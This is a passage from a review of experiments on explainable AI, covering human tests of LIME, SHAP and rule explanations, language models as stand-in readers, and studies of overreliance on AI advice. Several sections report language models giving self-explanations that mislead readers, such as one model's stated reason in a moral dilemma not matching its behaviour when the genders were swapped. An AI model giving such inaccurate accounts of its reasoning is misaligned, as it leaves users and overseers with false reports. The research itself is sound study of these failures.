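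Two experiments from 2023 illustrate how much a comparison can depend on the details of the test. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP, using a model that sorted homes in Boston into low, medium and high prices. The 46 participants had technical backgrounds. In a trial run, people had relied on their own interpretations of names like "crime rate" instead of reading the explanations, so the researchers renamed the inputs F1 to F5.

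Participants first saw explanations for three homes, then answered questions about two others that the model had misclassified. Scores were about the same for LIME and SHAP. The researchers then added explanations of counterfactual cases and misclassified homes, and repeated the questions. Scores rose for both methods and were now significantly higher for LIME.

However, the scores included points for several kinds of answers. On predictions of the model's output alone, LIME users got 31 of 48 right and SHAP users got 23 of 44, which isn't a significant difference. The second round also used the same two homes as the first, so some of the improvement may again come from practice.

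Participants complained more about presentation than about the calculations behind the methods. SHAP's charts changed scale from case to case, so a long bar could stand for a tiny contribution. LIME showed ranges of values, such as F1 between 0.26 and 0.36. These gave people a cut-off to work with but confused them when the ranges differed between similar homes.

*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) used a different kind of test and found three methods of explaining image classifications about equally good. Visitors to a website saw an almost black picture, which gradually revealed the pixels that a method had ranked as most relevant to the classifier, and typed what they thought the object was. Over 3,836 rounds, they recognised 75 percent of objects with occlusion, 84 percent with layer-wise relevance propagation, and 88 percent with a prototype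 network, which revealed more of each picture. They recognised 81 percent when the website revealed regions that other people had picked out.

These visitors were identifying objects, not predicting the classifier's output, so the results show that the methods highlight recognisable parts of objects. If a classifier identified huskies by the snow around them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the snow, which would make people do badly on this test.

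### Rules and weights

More recent work hasn't found one kind of explanation that always works best either, but it helps explain why. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how a neural network would classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six measurements of each. Some people received a list of weights. To use it, they had to multiply each measurement by its weight, add up the results and check whether the total was above zero. Others received a decision tree with questions like "Is the alcohol above 11?" A third group sometimes saw weights and sometimes a tree. The weights and the tree were both simplified versions of the network, and each agreed with it on 90 percent of the cases in the test.

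Participants made some predictions with the explanation on screen and others from memory. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree got 78.7 percent right, and people who could see the weights got 65.6 percent. For wines, people working from memory got 72.3 percent right if they had seen the weights and 63.9 percent if they had seen the tree. The researchers note that the mushroom data follow a less linear pattern, which suits a tree, and that the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

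Interviews with 24 students suggest why weights were easier to remember. Some students skipped the arithmetic and learned only which measurements counted for a class and which counted against it. To use a tree, a person has to remember exact numbers in the right order. One student recalled a cut-off of 0.72 as 0.56, and a single error like that can lead to the wrong branch.

In a second task, participants had to change one measurement so that the network's output would flip. A refused borrower has the same problem when working out what to change. For wines, people who had learned the weights succeeded 43.6 percent of the time, and people who had learned the tree succeeded 26.8 percent of the time. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference. These success rates are lower than those for forward simulation, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that reasoning backwards from an output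 is harder. This is plausible, but the percentages aren't directly comparable, because a coin flip gets half of the forward predictions right, while in this task people had to choose one of six measurements and decide how far to move it.

Everyone in the experiment learned from some explanation, so the experiment compares forms of explanation only with each other. Another 300 people failed the initial comprehension questions and didn't take part, so the results describe only the volunteers who could read the displays, roughly half of the total.

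### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

In a prediction test, people get credit for correctly predicting the model's output even when that output is wrong. A high score is evidence that someone has learned something about the model's decision rule, but not that they know when to overrule the model.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both abilities in the same people. In its four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a formula that adds a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Only some participants could see the formula.

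In the first experiment, participants predicted the model's estimate for each apartment, then saw the actual estimate, and finally estimated the selling price themselves. The two versions of the model gave the same rounded estimate for all but one of the apartments, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's estimates most accurately. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

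Better predictions of the model didn't lead to better estimates of prices. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who used an eight-feature version whose formula was hidden, and the two groups' price estimates were about equally accurate. All the groups with a model estimated prices better than people without one, but on average they would have done better still by adopting the model's estimates.

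Participants who could see the model's formula corrected its estimate for an unusual apartment less than those who couldn't. The apartment, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it adds $350,000 per bathroom however few bedrooms there are. The invented apartment had no true price to compare with, but the model also overpriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and there the participants who saw the formula ended up further from the actual selling price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave similar results.

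Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible reasons. People looking at a formula may have too much to read and overlook the unusual number of bathrooms. Or, having accurately predicted the model's estimate, which was too high for this apartment, they may become attached to that number.

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and with this design the formula did no detectable harm. The researchers had first tried a version in which people gave their initial estimates one apartment at a time, between looks at the model. Those who saw the short formula soon made initial estimates close to the model's, apparently because they had learned its pricing rule and started to use it themselves. Learning the rule counts as success in a prediction test, but people who adopt a model's rule may also adopt its mistakes.

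The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the step in which participants predicted the model's estimate. Those who saw the formula still corrected the model less, so attachment to their own predictions can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

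## Studies that use language models as stand-in readers

Experiments with people are expensive, and each additional version of an explanation adds to the cost. Testing six methods with three settings each takes 18 groups, or 360 volunteers at 20 per group. Most researchers therefore test only a few methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) say in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* that researchers often pick the popular ones without much justification.

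Language models can make the predictions instead of people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 630,000 predictions from five language models, not counting those made without explanations. This is almost 300 times as many as Hase and Bansal collected from their students.

### Trained agents

In 2022, Chen, Johnson and colleagues used small machine-learning models as stand-ins, rather than language models. They trained one model, which they called an agent, for each explanation method. Each training example paired what a participant would see, such as a person's details and LIME scores, with the right answer to the participant's question. The researchers then measured the agent's accuracy on examples they had kept out of training. If an agent with LIME scores does much better than one without, the scores contain information that helps to answer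 the question.

The researchers compared agents with people on three tasks. On Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, LIME ranked first and anchors second for both agents and people. For each of the other two tasks, the researchers recruited 80 online workers, 20 per type of explanation. In one, the workers said whether a model's output would rise if one input increased. In the other, they said whether someone had corrupted the model's training data by filling in missing ages with the average age. One of the explanations came from a GAM, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

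| Explanation | Rising output: agent | Rising output: people | Corrupted data: agent | Corrupted data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents correctly identified the large differences. LIME was far ahead on the first task, and SHAP and GAM were far ahead on the second. The small differences they found didn't hold for people. On the first task, SHAP made the agent 4.6 points more accurate, but people with SHAP scored 7.2 points lower than people without explanations.

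People also scored far below the agents throughout. An agent with enough training is closer to the perfect reasoner of decision theory than to a human volunteer. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using agents to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

### From agents to language models

Researchers can give a language model the same instructions and explanations as a volunteer, without training it specially for the task. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models the tasks from an experiment by Celar and Byrne. The original participants had rated explanations from an app that predicted, for example, whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, and had then predicted the app's output. The language models reproduced most of the original conclusions. How closely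 they matched depended on the model and on whether it had access to its earlier answers, so a researcher without the human results would not have known which model and setup to trust.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge models' explanations of their own answers. In one example, GPT-4, a leading model at the time, said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find.

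The researchers asked both people and GPT-4 whether an explanation implied an answer to such follow-up questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On yes-or-no questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between one person and another. On questions about which of two replies the explained model would prefer, it was 0.30 between GPT-4 and people and 0.27 between one person and another. The older GPT-3 agreed with people much less, with a kappa of 0.34 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.06 on the preference questions.

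GPT-4 was thus about as good a substitute for a person as another person was. But people didn't agree much with each other, and they were judging what a text implied, which is different from predicting what a model will do, especially if the model's explanation is unfaithful.

### How much self-explanations help model readers

Mayne and colleagues tested the self-explanations of 18 language models that were current at the start of 2026. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions of people, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Another language model, the reader, then predicted the first model's answer for a real record that differed from the original description in at most two details. Each reader made predictions with and without the explanation.

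The researchers measured the benefit with the Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the reader's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the explanation has delivered 0.06 of a possible 0.20, so the NSG is 0.30. A rise from 0.60 to 0.66 is just as large in points but gives only 0.15, because more improvement was possible. A negative value means that the explanations misled the reader.

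Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or an NSG of 11 to 36.5 percent. The NSG varied by subject, from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes.

Depending on the model, roughly 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

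Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell only slightly, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models. They take the difference as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. The small drop also suggests that most of the benefit doesn't depend on such knowledge.

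Self-explanations did worse on the messier material in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which started from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers used a language model to find odd behaviour, edit the prompt and check whether the behaviour changed. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A reader saw the conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour.

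The researchers tried five readers of different strengths. Ordinary self-explanations from two Qwen models helped none of the readers. The researchers then trained both Qwen models on tens of thousands of reports from such investigations to name the causes of their behaviour and the edits that would change it. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate.

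Karvonen and colleagues think the trained models named specific edits confidently but were often wrong. The strong readers already predicted well from the conversation alone, so they had little room to improve and more room to get worse. A researcher who had tested only a weak reader would have concluded that the training worked.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In Mayne and colleagues' study, an explanation only had to convey how a handful of listed details affected a yes-or-no answer. A long conversation contains many more possible causes, and they aren't listed.

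Karvonen and colleagues also gave strong readers three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and none of the tools improved their predictions. In one case, a chatbot looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned, after copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The tool's descriptions suggested that the chatbot was thinking of famous streamers, so the reader wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, the reader had noticed where the name came from.

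### Attributions in words and self-explanations

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, acting as the reader, then predicted the models' answers to other questions about the same passages, across 1,204 question pairs.

To make the attributions comparable with self-explanations, the researchers turned them into sentences. Some followed a fixed template, beginning "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". For others, a language model rewrote the attribution in more fluent prose. The self-explanations were either step-by-step reasoning that a model produced before answering or a justification it produced afterwards. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of the reader's predictions that exactly matched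 the model's answer.

| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

An attribution written in a stiff template worked better than the model's own fluent justification, and making the attribution more fluent removed most of its benefit. The unit of attribution also mattered, because single words gave the reader too little context.

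The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Reasoning by Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, not about the particular model. In one of their examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office, which practically gives the answer away.

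### Readers that don't need the explanation

A model reader can also do well by solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Like Hase and Bansal, they chose cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them.

Some language-model readers received only the names of the categories, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if they matched every correct output, they must also have matched at least 40 percent of the wrong ones. Language models apparently make many of the same mistakes as the classifiers, so they can predict a classifier's outputs without learning anything about it, an advantage people may not have.

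Explanations added little to these scores, whether or not they seemed informative. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one method described the theme behind "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "board-certified". Another method listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as a theme that counted against "dentist". The stand-in readers averaged 0.712 with either method.

Researchers can block this shortcut by renaming the categories "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that readers have to learn what the classifier does from its examples and explanations. But an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the new names stand for. When Poché and colleagues tried a placebo explanation that only named the predicted category, such as "surgeon", it scored higher than every real method they tested.

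Their readers were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might use explanations better. The researchers recommend using several readers, harder tasks and more cases where the explained model is wrong, and always including a placebo of this kind.

### People and model readers on similar questions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also by Hong and Roth, is the only 2026 study of self-explanations described here that tested people as well as language models. The models being explained answered yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Readers saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

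The human readers were 28 volunteer university students, most of them frequent users of language models. They worked with explanations by GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, a gain of about 15 correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The language models gained far more than people did, with accuracy rising on average by about 0.30 for a weak reader (GPT-3.5) and about 0.15 for a stronger one (GPT-4.1). However, people had to guess every time, while the language models could decline to answer, which the researchers counted as a mistake. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, GPT-3.5 answered about 85 percent of questions, up from about 52 percent without them, and its accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.74. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have been about 0.68 without explanations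 and 0.81 with them, so more than half of its gain came from answering more often.

The remaining gain of 0.13 is still several times the gain for people, although the language models were tested on a larger set of questions. People and the language model gave the same prediction 60 percent of the time without explanations and 59 percent with them, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

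The volunteers' notes suggest some reasons for their small gain. Many already assumed that the model would answer similar questions in the same way, and they were often right. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up question, but some were persuasive without being relevant. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and gave up a correct prediction.

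A weaker language model doesn't seem to be a better substitute for a person. Without explanations, the volunteers were nearly as accurate as coin tosses, but they gained much less from the explanations than the weak model did. A model reader's gain therefore shows that a text contains usable information, but doesn't show that people will use it. When a strong model gains nothing from an explanation, the explanation may be useless, or the model may already have had the information a person would have learned from it.

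The best argument for using language models as readers is the one Chen, Johnson and colleagues made for their agents, that they can narrow down a long list of explanations before researchers test the most promising ones on people. Their agents were right about large differences, but none of these studies shows that language models rank explanation methods in the same order as people who make the same predictions.

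## Experiments in which people decide with a model's advice

A credit officer has to decide whether to follow the output of the lender's model, but she doesn't have to predict it, because it is on her screen. Many researchers have therefore given people a model's advice, with or without an explanation, and counted how many of their decisions were right.

### The standard experiment

Researchers usually recruit members of the public through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people do short tasks for pay. Participants answer perhaps 10 to 50 questions whose answers the researchers already know, such as whether a hotel review is fake or whether a student dropped out of university. Ideally, one group works without the model, a second (the prediction-only group) sees the model's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation.

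The researchers then compare the groups' accuracy and their reliance, which is how often people's final answers match the advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. People who see the advice immediately might have given the same answer without it, so a match doesn't prove that the advice influenced them. Some researchers therefore use a two-step design, in which people answer alone, see the advice, and can then change their answer.

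Fok and Weld pointed out in 2023 that judging reliance by outcomes can penalise sensible behaviour. In the earlier example, the best anyone could do with the five applicants whose late payments were spread over the year was to refuse them all, although one would have repaid. Judged by outcomes, an officer who follows the model's advice to refuse them has overrelied once. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether people follow the model when it is more likely to be right than they are. That is harder to measure, and the experiments below judge reliance by outcomes.

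### How more agreement affects accuracy

Suppose a volunteer judges whether 100 reviews are genuine or fake, and the model's advice is right for 80 of them. Without explanations, she follows 70 percent of the right advice and 50 percent of the wrong advice. She therefore judges 66 reviews correctly, 56 by following right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice.

Now suppose explanations make her follow the model's advice 10 percentage points more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. She gets 64 correct answers from following right advice and 8 from rejecting wrong advice, or 72 in total. She is no better at telling right advice from wrong, but her accuracy has risen by 6 points because most of the advice was right. The same change in her behaviour would have a different effect with a less accurate model.

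| Model's accuracy | Her accuracy without explanations | Her accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 56% | 52% |

In general, if the model is right with probability p and agreement rises by d on both kinds of advice, accuracy on a two-choice task changes by d(2p − 1). So when a model is much better than people, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by being persuasive. In the first row, she would have done even better, at 80 percent, if she had followed all the advice without reading anything.

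### Results from 2018 to 2020

The hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues later re-analysed used a model of this kind. It was reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Lai and Tan assigned 80 online workers to each group, and each worker judged 20 reviews. The model judged 87 percent of reviews correctly.

| What people saw with each review | Accuracy |
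|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

One line about the model's overall accuracy helped slightly more than the heatmap, even though it contains no information about any particular review. People followed 78.7 percent of the model's answers when they saw real heatmaps and 73.4 percent when they saw placebo heatmaps that highlighted random words. Even with the placebo, they followed the model significantly more often than when they saw only its answer. They tended to follow right answers more often than wrong ones, but this difference wasn't statistically significant in the group with real heatmaps. Much of the gain could therefore have come from persuasion, as in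 the first row of the invented example.

Lai and Tan also told some people, falsely, that the model was only 50 percent accurate. These people still made more accurate decisions than those given no figure. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", which suggests that many participants had treated any accuracy figure as a recommendation.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) tested 300 online workers, who judged either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. The explanations were rules called anchors. On the income task, where the AI was right about 84 percent of the time, people were more accurate with its advice than without it, whether or not the advice came with anchors. The difference between the two kinds of advice wasn't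 significant. On the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69 percent of the time and people working alone about 64 percent, neither kind of advice changed accuracy significantly.

With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But only 14 of the 200 people who received advice were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanations. The researchers note that without a prediction-only group, they would have wrongly concluded that explanations help.

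In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that persuading people to follow the AI would improve their accuracy much less. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, and about 100 remained in each group after screening. Two tasks used the beer and book reviews that Guo and colleagues also re-analysed, with an AI that was right 84 percent of the time. The third used logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools, on which the AI scored 65 percent and people 67 percent. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy, but on the review tasks, anyone who simply copied the AI could not earn the largest bonuses.

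The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. On the beer reviews, this group got 89 percent right, better than either the AI or people working alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. People who also saw LIME highlights got 88 percent right. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, even when a researcher had written or selected them by hand.

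On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the highlights made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help and learned to distrust it.

They also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people agree with the AI less often in those cases, but didn't significantly raise their accuracy.

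### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld proposed that only explanations that let people verify an AI's answer can help them perform better than they or the AI would alone. For example, if an AI says there is a way out of a maze and draws the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. A list of the features that influenced the AI would not let them verify its answer.

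Whether an explanation format passes this test depends on the task. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight. If an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Faithfulness matters little on this view, because an explanation can misdescribe how the AI reached its answer and still prove that the answer is right.

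Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and confidence as with explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among experiments where people with the AI did not outperform the AI alone. Complementary performance is also a high bar. Lai and Tan's heatmaps count as a failure in this table, although people did much better with them than with the model's answer alone.

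### Explanations that make checking cheap

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of trusting the AI. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem.

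Across five studies, 731 online workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

In the first study, highlighting the path did not reliably change how often people followed the AI's wrong advice in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are tedious to solve, people who saw the path followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. They also chose the right exit more often, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

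The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right, up..."). These contain the same information, but tracing them through a maze takes a lot of work. With the directions, people followed wrong advice more often than with the highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation.

In another study, the model's suggested path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice, though only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied on the model less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so carelessness was partly a response to low pay. Results from all experiments with online workers should therefore be treated with caution, since these workers may put in less effort than someone with more at stake.

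Anyone willing to trace the written directions could have verified the answer, which makes them a useful test of the two theories. Being able to check was not enough. Fok and Weld partly allow for this, since they describe verification as a matter of degree that depends on the effort it takes. But the theory based on effort also predicts that a perfectly clear path won't help in a small maze, where finding the exit is about as easy as checking the path. It could also explain the results for beer reviews, because a short review takes only a few seconds to read and highlights can't save much effort.

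However, explanations are unusually likely to help with mazes. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that participants could recognise without special knowledge. When a loan model wrongly refuses someone, the explanation may point to the applicant's four late payments, which are a sensible reason to refuse and so don't reveal the mistake.

### Interfaces that make people think first

A third approach leaves the explanation as it is and changes when people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause can stop a doctor from settling on the first diagnosis. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the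 main source of carbohydrates 75 percent of the time.

The researchers tried three forcing designs, in which people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrates.

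| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people given a wrong suggestion still did far worse than people without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people using these designs did slightly worse when the AI was right. The designs seem to have made people more sceptical without making them much better at recognising when the AI was wrong. People also found them more complex.

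Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mainly benefit people who enjoy hard thinking. Their results supported this on only one of two measures. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking made the best possible replacement 11 percent of the time with forcing and 2 percent without. For everyone else, the figures were 6 and 3 percent, which isn't a significant difference. On the other measure, identifying the source of carbohydrates, both groups improved by similar amounts.

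There was no prediction-only group, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations contributed anything. Delaying a bare suggestion might have worked equally well.

The meal results also bear on the other two theories. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the AI's mistakes came from overlooking the one with the most carbohydrates. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that the pasta, say, was missing, but hardly anyone did in the ordinary designs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a checkable explanation is enough, but it fits the cost theory, because checking the list takes about as much effort as finding the pasta oneself.

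None of these experiments varied all three conditions together. Making advice easier to check has the best evidence so far, since the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes and apparently raised overall accuracy. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance in a more realistic task but did not improve overall performance.

### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Language models often give supporting details with their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these details explanations, although they are arguments that the answer is correct and don't necessarily describe how the model reached it.

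The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. In the main experiment, the researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources.

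Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, as in the invented example. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and they reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a source gives people something outside the model to check the answer against.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. People can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. But the contradictions had arisen naturally, in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

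### Harmful changes of mind

The two-step design can show whether advice corrects people's wrong answers or leads them to abandon right ones. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. All received an AI's advice, and 102 also saw SHAP figures. The original AI was 98 percent accurate, but the researchers tampered with its inputs so that its advice was right only half the time.

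The advice did more harm than good, since participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times on average and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The researchers conclude that explanations can add to this harm by making the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more harmful switches. But among people who trusted the AI and held it responsible to similar degrees, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches.

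The direct evidence that explanations did harm is weak. The correlation between seeing SHAP figures and making harmful switches was 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over twelve cars. With 200 people, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured people's attitudes, using a questionnaire after the task. Some people might therefore have described the AI as competent because they had already followed it several times.

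Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, also used a two-step design. Their 283 participants predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with AI advice that was right 73 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 percent before the advice to 72.3 percent after it. When the AI disagreed with participants' first answer, they switched 48 percent of the time if the AI was right and 34 percent if it was wrong.

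The researchers hid an instruction to choose a particular answer in one of the explanations, and 87 percent of the people who received this test missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. People spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Experiments that average over all cases may therefore include many explanations that nobody read.

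### Methods compared head to head

Spillner and colleagues also compared three ways of presenting feature attributions. Some people saw the important entries highlighted in the student's record, some saw a bar chart, and some read a text. When the AI disagreed with people, their odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting had no significant effect.

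Text was more persuasive, but not necessarily more useful. Readers without experience of AI switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. The odds ratios are also very uncertain, with intervals of about 2 to 22 for text and 1 to 21 for bar charts. The researchers added the text and bar charts in a second round, with a different AI, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

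In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a larger comparison of methods, with 796 online workers. Participants saw explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York and chose the model they thought would be more accurate, rather than receiving advice about a case. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, which made the second model worse at predicting New York prices.

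Some people saw SHAP figures. Others saw the weights of a readable formula fitted with one of two standard techniques, ridge or lasso. A placebo group saw random numbers in the same kind of bar chart. The researchers used two versions of the data, one with 19 numerical features and one that added eight more, mostly yes-or-no categories. The table shows the share of correct choices.

| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features |
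|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

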